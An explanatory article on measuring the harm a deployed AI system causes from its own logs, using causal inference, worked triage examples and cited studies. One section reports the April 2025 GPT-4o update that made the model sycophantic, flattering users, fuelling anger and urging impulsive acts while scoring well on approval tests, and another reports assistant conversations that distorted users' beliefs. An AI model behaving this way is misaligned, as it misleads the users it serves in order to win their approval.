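# Estimating the Harm a Deployed AI System Causes When Its Own Outputs Decide Which Actions Are Taken

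## Why a deployed model's logs mislead about its harm

Many AI systems now choose or influence what happens to the people who use them. A streaming service's recommender picks the film at the top of the page, a search engine's model decides which advertisements appear and where, and a medical app advises one patient to rest at home and another to see a doctor. Operators log the inputs, the system's response, and what happened next in each case. Estimating the harm a deployed system causes means working out, from these logs and sometimes from experiments, how many bad outcomes its choices caused that some other way of choosing would have avoided. The methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Researchers in online advertising, recommender systems and clinical medicine have each developed parts of them.

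A deployed system's outputs decide which actions are taken, so its logs record outcomes only for the actions it selected, in the cases where it selected them. A plain average over these logs can misstate the harm by a wide margin, and can even make the more dangerous action look safer.

An *action* is what the system does in a case, such as the advice it gives, the item it shows or the answer it sends. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each case, and the *deployed policy* is the one that was running when the operator collected the logs. The *propensity* of an action in a given case is the probability that the deployed policy would take it. *Recommendations as treatments* (Joachims, London and colleagues, 2021) describes recommender systems in these terms and compares a recommender to a doctor choosing a treatment, because both can observe only the outcome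 of the action they choose. With two possible actions, every case has two possible outcomes, one for each action, and one of them is never observed. If a patient stays at home on an app's advice, we can find out whether they later went to hospital, but not what would have happened if the app had referred them.

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, illustrates the problem. According to Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, AI in the British health service's patient app will direct people to general practitioners, pharmacies or emergency departments and will reach 200,000 people in its first year; health leaders have questioned the evidence base. Much of the evidence on such tools concerns accuracy. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category, and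 the best of them agreed with an existing algorithm in 56.1% of 10,000 real cases. This figure measures how often two systems give the same advice, but measuring how the advice affected patients requires data on their outcomes.

### A triage assistant

An invented assistant serves 100,000 patients, of whom 80% are at low risk and 20% at high risk. It either advises a patient to stay at home or refers the patient to a doctor. It gives home advice to 95% of the low-risk patients and 10% of the high-risk patients, and refers the rest. The choice is random within each risk group, so the propensity of home advice is 0.95 for every low-risk patient and 0.10 for every high-risk patient. The *harm outcome*, meaning the recorded bad event whose frequency the system may change, is hospitalisation. Among low-risk patients, 1% are hospitalised after a referral and 1.5% after home advice. Among high-risk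 patients, the rates are 8% and 12%. Home advice is therefore the worse action for both groups, making hospitalisation 1.5 times as likely as a referral does.

| | Patients | Home advice | Hospitalisations after home advice | Referral | Hospitalisations after referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80,000 | 76,000 | 1,140 (1.5%) | 4,000 | 40 (1%) |
| High risk | 20,000 | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 18,000 | 1,440 (8%) |
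| All | 100,000 | 78,000 | 1,380 (1.77%) | 22,000 | 1,480 (6.73%) |

If every patient had received home advice, the hospitalisation rate would have been 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.6%, compared with 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4% if the assistant had referred everyone. Home advice for all therefore adds 1.2 percentage points. An operator whose dashboard does not split patients by risk sees only the bottom row, 1.77% after home advice and 6.73% after referral, and could conclude that home advice cuts the rate by nearly five points, or almost three quarters. If the operator then extended home advice to everyone, hospitalisations would rise from 2,860 to 3,600.

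The misleading difference of −4.96 points combines the harm from home advice with a difference in risk between the two groups of patients. Of the 78,000 patients who received home advice, 97% were at low risk. If the assistant had referred them instead, 1.18% would have gone to hospital rather than 1.77%, so the advice increased their rate by 0.59 points and caused 460 extra hospitalisations. But these patients would have done much better than the other 22,000 whatever the advice. If the assistant had referred everybody, the rates would have been 1.18% for them and 6.73% for the others. That difference of 5.55 points has nothing to do with the effect of advice, and it is almost ten times as large as the harm. It therefore outweighs the harm in the raw comparison, where 0.59 − 5.55 = −4.96.

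### Confounding, and what removes it

A *confounder* is something that affects both which action the system takes and the outcome. Here it is the patient's health, which the two risk groups summarise. Referral looks worse in the logs when the assistant is better at picking out sick patients to refer.

Records of human decisions can mislead in the same way. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients in each group. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors used it more often for large stones, which were harder to treat. Of the 350 surgical patients, 263 had large stones, compared with 80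 of the 350 others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

When the confounder is recorded, an analyst can correct for it by comparing cases that share the same value of it. In the triage example, the analyst compares home advice with referral separately among low-risk and high-risk patients, then averages the two results, weighting them 80 to 20 to match the whole population. This calculation gave the figures of 3.6% and 2.4%, and it uses only numbers from the assistant's own logs.

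An operator who stored each propensity at the moment of decision can undo the confounding, for instance by reweighting the logged outcomes, even when nobody can name the confounder. Among patients who all had the same probability of receiving home advice, only chance decided who received it. Those who did and those who did not are therefore alike in every other respect, recorded or unrecorded, apart from random variation. If the assistant had tossed a fair coin for every patient, the raw rates would have been about 3.6% and 2.4% without any correction, but half of the high-risk patients would have been sent home. Joachims and colleagues similarly note that data from a recommender that chooses uniformly at random would need no correction, but that operators can hardly expose users to one.

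When a model's output drives the action taken, the confounders are, strictly, the model's inputs rather than the model itself. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmission within 30 days. A clinician sees the prediction and decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment. Earlier work had called the resulting distortion "confounding medical interventions". Feng and colleagues renamed it "interfering medical interventions" because the prediction does not confound the relation between treatment and outcome. It affects the patient's health only by influencing what the clinician does. The patient's age, symptoms and history do confound that relation, because they affect the score, and hence the advice, and also make hospitalisation more or less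 likely.

What an operator should record depends on how the patient's condition influences the triage advice. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) shows that adjusting for a recommender's own predictions is enough to break the loop between its recommendations and the data it learns from, because the loop runs only through those predictions. By the same logic, if the patient's condition influences the advice only through the assistant's score, comparing patients with equal scores removes the confounding, even though the score is not itself the confounder. This no longer holds when someone else also influences the action. For example, a nurse might review the advice and refer any patient who sounds breathless on the telephone. Breathlessness then affects both the advice and the outcome without passing through the score, and if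 the nurse does not record it, adjusting for the score will not remove the bias.

Bottou and colleagues found a reversal of this sort in the logs of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The engine's model estimated the probability of a click on each ad in the main column of a results page. The researchers wanted to know whether the top ad's estimate, *q*₁, helped predict clicks on the second ad, whose own estimate was *q*₂. From three consecutive hours of traffic, they took pages with at least two main-column ads, randomly drew 2,000 with *q*₁ below 0.15 and 2,000 with *q*₁ of 0.15 or more, and counted clicks on the second ad.

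| Clicks on the second ad | All pages | *q*₂ low | *q*₂ high |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*₁ low | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| *q*₁ high | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Over all pages, the second ad was clicked more often beneath a top ad with a high estimate, but within each level of *q*₂, the second ad's own estimate, it was clicked less often. According to Bottou and colleagues, the most likely explanation is the user's intention. People looking to buy something click more ads in every position, and their queries also raise both estimates. Splitting the pages by *q*₂ holds intention roughly constant, and the remaining difference suggests that a strong top ad takes clicks away from the one below.

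The table is stronger evidence that such reversals occur in practice than for any conclusion about advertising. The counts are small, and none of the three gaps reaches two standard errors. Among pages with low *q*₂, for example, the gap is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.75. A more serious problem, which the researchers themselves raise, is that another confounder nobody considered might reverse the conclusion again. *q*₂ is only a proxy for what the user wanted. Without recorded probabilities from a randomised choice, an analyst can never be sure of having split the data enough.

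### Missing overlap

Everything so far relied on the assistant sometimes giving each kind of advice to each kind of patient. *Overlap* is the condition that every action being evaluated had a propensity above zero in the relevant cases. The triage example narrowly meets this condition, since its smallest propensity is 0.05, for referring a low-risk patient.

Suppose the assistant is now deterministic, giving home advice to all low-risk patients and referring all high-risk ones. In the logs, the hospitalisation rate is 1.5% after home advice and 8% after referral. If everyone had home advice, the low-risk patients would contribute 0.8 × 1.5%, or 1.2 percentage points, to the overall rate. The high-risk patients would contribute 0.2 times a rate that nobody has observed and that could in principle be anywhere from zero to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to 21.2%.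 A log of ten million patients would determine the 1.5% to another decimal place or two but leave the range as wide as before. The operator knows the propensities exactly, but this does not help because they are all 0 or 1.

This failure differs from confounding and needs a different remedy. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, states that without this condition, also called positivity, observations cannot support causal conclusions even where no confounding exists. The failure also differs from a chance gap in the data. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations of case and action that are possible but happen to be rare or absent in the data from combinations that cannot occur, and describes the second situation as a fundamental limit on what anyone can identify. Under the original assistant, a small clinic with twenty high-risk patients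 has a 12% chance of a log in which none of them received home advice. Data from more patients will fill that gap, but no number of patients will fill it under the deterministic assistant.

Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems often use deterministic policies, because a randomised policy is inefficient and risky when there are very many possible actions. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats fully deterministic logging as a harder problem than ordinary gaps in overlap, where the deployed policy still randomises among some of the actions. Feng and colleagues point out that overlap is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate, presumably because clinicians who trust a model rarely depart from it.

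A system can also look random when it is deterministic. The models in Bontrup's test give a probability to each triage category, so a case might be rated 70% emergency and 30% routine. Those figures express the model's confidence. If the app always displays the more probable category, the propensities are 1 and 0. Similarly, the assistant's 95% is a propensity only because chance decides which low-risk patients get home advice. If the assistant instead referred exactly the 5% of low-risk patients who mention chest pain, 95% of the group would still get home advice, but only one action would have been possible for each patient.

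The failure is also easy to miss. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the standard reweighting estimator, applied to logs without overlap, in effect counts the outcomes of never-taken actions as zero, so it underestimates the average outcome. This makes a new policy look worse than it is when the outcome is revenue, but safer than it is when the outcome is harm. For the deterministic assistant, the estimator would put the hospitalisation rate under universal home advice at 1.2%, when the true rate is 3.6%.

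Any solution has to bring in information from another source. Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in users' clicks, since people click on different items even when a website always shows the same ranking. Their method is unbiased if every item that users might click under a new policy also has some chance of being clicked under the old one, and if an item's value after a click does not depend on what else was on the page. An app that gives each patient one piece of advice has no obvious equivalent. The other common response is to drop the cases without overlap. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating policies from logged data, argues that this usually changes the population that the answer describes, and that the dropped cases may be the ones of interest. If the assistant randomised its advice only among low-risk patients, an analyst who dropped the high-risk patients would correctly find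 that home advice adds half a point of risk for those who remain, but would miss that it adds four points for the high-risk group.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known real case, a project in the mid-1990s that trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records therefore held little information about how they fare without that care, which is what a decision to send them home depends on. The researchers held back their most accurate models, which were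 neural networks, because nobody could inspect them for similar rules.

The problem has persisted over time. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in pneumonia records from 1989, a history of asthma still appears to cut the odds of death by 20% after correction for the other recorded risk factors. In intensive-care data spanning three decades, patients with severely raised blood sodium died less often than patients just at the edge of the healthy range, apparently because doctors treat severe cases aggressively. A model trained on such data and put in charge of treatment could divert care from the patients who benefit most from it.

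### Accuracy and retraining

Predictive accuracy measured after deployment comes from the same logs and has the same defect, yet many operators take a steady figure as reassurance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example in which a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model gets better at telling long survivors from short ones. A fall in accuracy can mislead too. When clinicians act on a warning and prevent the event, the warning is recorded as a false alarm, so an alert based on raw accuracy can go off for a model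 that is helping patients.

Retraining on the logs passes the distortion on to the next model. In the triage data, 8.4% of high-risk patients went to hospital. The rate is low because the assistant referred nine in ten of them. If a new model learns 8.4% as these patients' risk, and the operator's rule sends home anyone below 10%, all high-risk patients now get home advice, and 12% of them go to hospital. The next model learns the 12%, so the rule refers them all again. The rate then drops to 8%, and after another round of training the rule sends them home. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, describes this cycle in general terms, in which retraining fits the model to the data its predecessor produced, deployment shifts the data again, and the model in use is never the right one. Other loops settle into a stable but harmful pattern.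 *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, under a rule that denies an artificial lung to anyone below 10%. The patients die without the treatment, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at zero. Both examples use a deterministic rule to act on the prediction, so each round of logs also lacks the cases that could have exposed the mistake.

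## Choosing the harm, the comparison and the time span

The triage log supports more than one figure for the harm the assistant causes. Compared with referring everyone, sending everyone home adds 1.2 percentage points to the hospitalisation rate, or 1,200 cases per 100,000 patients, while the assistant as deployed adds 0.46 points, or 460 cases. Both figures are correct, and the second is lower because the assistant sends only some patients home, nearly all of them at low risk. Before choosing a method, an operator therefore has to fix the *estimand*, the exact quantity to be estimated. This means deciding which outcome counts as harm, how long to keep counting, and which *comparison policy* to measure the harm against.

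### Comparisons and the decisions they inform

This section adds two more assumptions to the triage example. The assistant's previous version was identical except that it sent home 5% of high-risk patients instead of 10%. Before the service had any assistant, nurses sent home 80% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk ones.

| Comparison | Change in hospitalisations | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
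| Home advice or referral for a high-risk patient | +4 points | What to advise patients of this kind |
| Home advice for all or referral for all | +1,200 per 100,000 | Which advice to use if everyone must get the same |
| Deployed policy or referral for all | +460 per 100,000 | Whether to replace the assistant with blanket referral |
| Deployed version or previous version | +40 per 100,000 | Whether to release the new version or roll it back |
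| Deployed policy or nurses without AI | −20 per 100,000 | Whether to have the AI at all |
| Staying at home or seeing a doctor, for high-risk patients who follow the advice | +5.3 points | Which action to encourage, whoever recommends it |

The effect of a single recommendation matters to whoever writes the advice rules, but the total harm also depends on how often the assistant gives that advice. Home advice adds eight times as much risk for a high-risk patient as for a low-risk one (4 percentage points compared with 0.5). Yet only 80 of the 460 extra hospitalisations are among high-risk patients, because the assistant gives home advice to 2,000 of them, compared with 76,000 low-risk patients.

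Choosing one version over another usually has a much smaller effect, because two versions agree in most cases. Here they differ for 1,000 high-risk patients, and 4% of 1,000 is 40. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends holding the model version fixed during a study, because if the model is updated halfway through, the estimate describes neither version. Using the same model name throughout may not be enough, since a vendor can change the model it serves under that name (Zhang and Esposito, *Reliability of AI Agents*, 2026).

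Deploying the AI appears harmful compared with blanket referral and slightly protective compared with the nurses. The figure for the nurses assumes that they chose at random within each risk group, but a real nurse who hears a patient struggling for breath would probably choose better. Blanket referral would need 100,000 appointments instead of 22,000, and if waiting times grew, the hospitalisation rates after referral would no longer be 1% and 8%. The figure of 460 is of little use to an operator who cannot supply that many appointments.

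An AI's predictions can be informative without improving outcomes. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) separates two questions: whether an AI's output identifies patients who respond differently to treatment, and whether using that output improves outcomes. For tools that recommend actions, it compares the expected outcomes under the AI-supported rule and a reference rule.

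Often a person acts after seeing the recommendation. *2-Step Agent* (2026), which models a decision-maker who learns from a prediction, defines the effect of decision support as the expected outcome under the action chosen with it, minus the expected outcome under the action chosen without it. If a doctor would do the same thing either way, the effect is zero, however bad the advice. If every referred patient sees a doctor, and a quarter of the high-risk patients whom the assistant tells to stay at home also see one, the average effect of 4 points comes entirely from the other three quarters. For them, the effect of staying at home is 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 points.

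This calculation assumes that advice affects health only through what the patient does. The assumption would fail if a falsely reassured patient saw the doctor but played down the symptoms. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) makes the same assumption about professionals who receive algorithmic advice. Researchers running trials of chatbot use face a similar choice between measuring the effect of offering a chatbot and the effect of using one.

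### When people get used to the advice

Professionals change how they respond to a tool as they use it, so its effect depends on when the operator measures it. Wang and Baiocchi define the *immediate effect* as the change when someone receives assistance for the first time, and the *habituation effect* as the further change from having received it on every earlier decision. The two add up to the *global effect*, which compares constant assistance with none. Their *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the assistance with people who never had it.

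In a hypothetical triage service, nurses see the assistant's advice before they make the final decision. Without the assistant, 2.9% of patients go to hospital. With it, the rate falls to 2.7% at first, but after six months the nurses have stopped questioning the advice and the rate is 3.0%. The immediate effect is a benefit of 0.2 percentage points, habituation adds 0.3 points of harm, and the global effect is a harm of 0.1 points. If the service then withdraws the assistant while the nurses are out of practice, the rate might rise to 3.2%. In that case, withdrawing it would make things worse, at least until the nurses recovered their skills, even though introducing it was a mistake.

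A short trial would have shown only the benefit. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated use. They describe the evidence that people lose skills in this way as still early, so the last step of the example is only a possibility to test for.

### Why accuracy after deployment does not measure harm

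Accuracy figures from the deployed system cannot measure harm, because they compare predictions with outcomes under one policy, while harm is a difference between outcomes under two. The radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues shows how widely accuracy and harm can diverge. The numbers used here are invented but fit their assumptions. A cancer centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy helps only the second group. The centre used to treat everyone, but now treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours.

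| | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Model decides | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, with only two kinds of patient, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors whom the model rated likely to survive and the share of patients who died whom it rated unlikely to survive. The AUC rose from (70/120 + 50/80) ÷ 2 = 0.60 before deployment to (70/100 + 70/100) ÷ 2 = 0.70 afterwards, even though 20 more patients died.

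A model that helps patients can lose accuracy by the same arithmetic. Suppose a clinic starts giving a preventive drug to patients whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. The drug cuts the number of heart attacks among 100 high-risk patients from 40 to 20, while 100 untreated low-risk patients still have 10. The model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, even though the drug prevents 20 heart attacks.

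Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is no safer as a test. In both examples, the model is off by 20 percentage points after deployment. One model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and 30% did. The other predicted heart attacks in 40% of high-risk patients, and 20% had one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

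The researchers give a table for working out from the change in AUC whether a deployment did harm. It applies only if the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, the mix of patients stayed the same, and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. Few deployed systems are that simple, and the researchers offer the table only for checking models that were already deployed without a proper evaluation. In their simulations, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. They also found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance.

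### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a randomised comparison misses harm if the operator records the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

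Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compares users given the new model with users of the old one. The company measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Tests on fixed sets of prompts also looked good. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it, though some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and launched, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

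The A/B test estimated the update's effect on approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the update to win. A good result therefore mainly showed that the training had worked. A larger test with the same metrics would have measured approval more precisely but still missed the harm. The size of the harm remains unclear because OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people acted on bad encouragement.

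Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, based on testers' judgement if necessary, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and promised to announce subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That may help with users who later regret a conversation, but not with those who never notice that it misled them.

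### Errors in harm labels

Many harms, unlike hospital admissions, appear in the data only if somebody labels them. Users are the easiest source of labels, but they can miss harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe type, found in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who had visibly adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed continued belief rather than regret. An operator who counted complaints would therefore miss these cases, and would score many of them as successes if it counted thumbs-up instead.

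Paid reviewers introduce their own errors. Zhang and Esposito studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent, which three people scored between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall quality index. The stricter one joined in May, and the raw scores showed almost no trend over the period, but after correction for who had scored what, quality had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. This reviewer also flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than the other in the same batches, so his arrival would have made the agent's interviews look worse in quality but safer.

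Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because one reviewer had scored every batch and the others overlapped with her. They recommend having two raters score part of every batch and keeping at least one rater throughout. The correction is approximate, since the gap between the two main reviewers varied from batch to batch, and it cannot detect a drift in standards that all reviewers share. The wording of the label matters too. The two main reviewers disagreed most about latency, where they had to judge whether a pause was too long, and agreed about events such as a frozen video. Harm labels are likely to be more consistent if reviewers record whether the assistant told a patient with chest pain to stay at home than if they record whether its advice was unsafe.

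The same precautions apply when a model does the labelling. Zhang and Esposito treat each version of a model judge as a separate rater, so an operator who upgrades the judge should have both versions label a shared sample of old cases. Agreement with human raters also needs careful checking. In the Claude study, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a model could do this and still often confuse mild cases with moderate ones. A cheaper model that screened the conversations first also missed a little over a tenth of those with moderate or severe signs of potential harm or vulnerability.

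When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real harms a labeller catches. If the labeller catches a share *s* of the real harms and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless cases, a true harm rate *r* is measured as *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*). With a true rate of 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases gives a measured rate of 0.19%, nearly double. Comparisons between two policies are more reliable if the labeller makes the same errors on both, because the measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*, which makes it about 10% too small here. When the errors differ, the comparison can mislead. If a new version writes in a warmer tone and the labeller's false alarm rate rises to 0.2%, the measured harm rate rises to 0.29% even though the true rate is unchanged.

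### Delayed outcomes and short-term stand-ins

The hospitalisation rates in the triage example count admissions within 30 days of the advice, and a shorter period could reverse the result. Suppose doctors admit the sickest referred patients straight away. After three days, 5% of referred high-risk patients have been admitted, compared with 4% of those sent home. By day 30 the figures are 8% and 12%. An operator who stopped counting on day three would conclude that home advice protects high-risk patients.

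A patient who received advice last week has had little time to come to harm, so counting that patient as unharmed makes the newest version of the model look safer than it is. Waiting the full 30 days before counting each patient avoids this, but it delays detection if something is wrong.

Operators who cannot wait for the final outcome use a *surrogate*, an early measure that they hope will reflect it. Among people with the same recorded characteristics and the same surrogate value, the action taken must make no further difference to what happens later. A surrogate can predict the final outcome and still fail this test. Admission by day three fails it because, among high-risk patients not yet in hospital by then, 8.3% of those sent home are admitted later, compared with 3.2% of those referred.

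Some companies now use another kind of surrogate, a language model's predictions of how people would respond. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, checked such predictions against 417 headline tests that the website Upworthy had run on real visitors. Phrasing a headline as a question lowered the visitors' click rate by 0.116 percentage points. In the model's raw predictions the drop was 0.045 points, or 39% of the true effect. Calibrating the predictions on human data raised the estimate to 0.079 points at best. The researchers regard the gap as closed because the remaining difference is within sampling error, but the estimate is still only about two thirds of the human effect. If predictions understate harms in the same way, a dangerous change will look safer than it is. Persson and colleagues warn that predicting long-term outcomes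 adds further assumptions, because the model's prediction has to stand in for a short-term human response, which in turn has to stand in for the long-term one.

### Harm to people who are not users

Some of the people a system harms never appear in its logs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies lowered people's stated willingness to repair a conflict by 0.53 points on the study's scale, while raising their ratings of the replies' quality by 0.38 points and their intention to return by 0.51. The other person in the conflict bears part of the harm but cannot rate the reply. The study measured intentions rather than later behaviour, but Sharma and colleagues found signs of similar harm in Claude conversations. Potential distortions of belief most often concerned what other people were thinking or feeling, and some users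 had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

In the triage example, a patient with an infection who stays at home may pass it to others in the household. Referring every app user to a doctor would instead harm patients who never open the app, because they would wait longer to be seen. To count the people harmed in either group, an operator has to link records across households or compare whole clinics instead of individual patients.

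### A sample estimand for the triage assistant

The estimand covers adults who use the app for a new symptom between January and March and who could safely be given either the assistant's advice or a referral to a doctor. It is the number per 100,000 of them who would be hospitalised or die within 30 days of their first advice if the current version of the assistant advised everyone, minus the number if the app referred everyone to a doctor. It compares the advice given, whether or not patients follow it, and assumes enough appointments under both policies for waiting times to stay the same. Outcomes come from hospital and death registers, so a death at home counts even if the patient was never admitted. The model and its instructions stay fixed for the three months, and hospitalisations among other household members are a separate outcome. In the invented data, where nobody dies before reaching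 hospital, the difference is 460 per 100,000.

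## Randomising a slice of traffic and recording the probabilities

The triage assistant's harm can be estimated from its logs because it chooses part of its advice at random. Most deployed systems take the action with the highest score, so their operators have to add the randomness. *Exploration* means taking some actions at random, with known probabilities, in order to learn. The random draw takes a few lines of code, but keeping an accurate record of it is harder because other software and people often change the action before it reaches the user.

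### From the draw to the record

The operator first chooses whether to randomise the action itself, such as home advice or referral, or something earlier that leads to the action, such as a risk threshold. Safety rules should run before the draw so that no later rule needs to overturn it. For example, if the app must refer anyone with chest pain, referral is the only eligible action for those patients and has a propensity of 1. The software then gives each eligible action a probability, draws one, serves it and writes the record immediately.

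Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a Microsoft system that worked this way when choosing news stories for the MSN homepage. It stored the context, action and probability under an event key at the moment of decision, and added the outcome later under the same key. A similar record for one triage patient could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
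|---|---|---|
| Event key | 48213 | Links the outcome to the decision |
| Context | Low risk, with the patient's answers and score | Preserves the inputs the model used |
| Eligible actions | Home advice 0.95, referral 0.05 | Shows what could have happened |
| Action drawn | Referral | Separates the draw from later changes |
| Human override | None | Identifies cases where a person stepped in |
| Action served, with propensity | Referral, 0.05 | Supplies the figure for reweighting |
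| Model version and random seed | 4.2, seed 77190 | Lets engineers repeat the draw |
| Outcome | No hospitalisation by day 30 | Added after the same wait for every patient |

The context should be recorded as a copy of the inputs, because a linked database entry may change before an analyst reads it. The list of eligible actions matters most when an earlier stage narrows the choice. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders in which one model picks a shortlist from a large catalogue and another chooses from it. If a new shortlisting model adds items the old one never offered, overlap fails for those items, and an analyst can use the stored lists to measure how often this happens.

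### When something changes the action after the draw

Suppose a nurse reviews the advice for high-risk patients and refers 1,000 of the 2,000 for whom the assistant randomly chose home advice. The log now lists their action as referral but still gives the probability of home advice, 0.10. Reweighting counts each patient as one divided by the recorded probability, so that patients who received a rare action also represent similar patients who did not. The 18,000 patients whom the assistant itself referred count as 20,000, which is correct. The 1,000 overridden patients, who worried the nurse most, count as another 10,000 and so make up a third of the total weight for referred patients.

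MSN's editors sometimes locked a breaking story in place, and typical systems would have recorded only the editors' choice. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error by overriding 10% of the actions in the data used to train a policy. The policy's estimated performance on that data differed from its performance on clean test data by a factor of 3.0, whereas the two agreed to within 5% when the records were correct.

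An analyst can pair the drawn action with the probability of drawing it, or the served action with the probability of serving it, but must not mix the two. The first pairing measures the effect of the assistant's proposals with the nurse in place and is valid whatever she does. The second requires knowing what she would have done after either draw. For example, if she refers every breathless patient, the probability of serving a referral is 1 for them and 0.90 for other high-risk patients.

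Caches and fallbacks can also make the log misleading, even when no one intervenes. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, explain that Netflix chooses artwork for each member once a day, for the roughly 500 titles that the member is most likely to see. For other titles it uses the most popular image. If an operator randomised the artwork before this fallback step, the fallback image would always appear for those other titles, even though the log might give it a probability of 10%. A stored choice would also repeat one random draw over many views, so an analyst who treated each view as a new draw would overstate the precision of the estimate.

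In advertising, several stages may follow the ranking model. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes systems in which auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules change the model's choice without leaving a usable record. The paper treats the propensities as unavailable and predicts outcomes with a model instead. It recommends a live test when a new policy would often choose ads unlike those in the logs.

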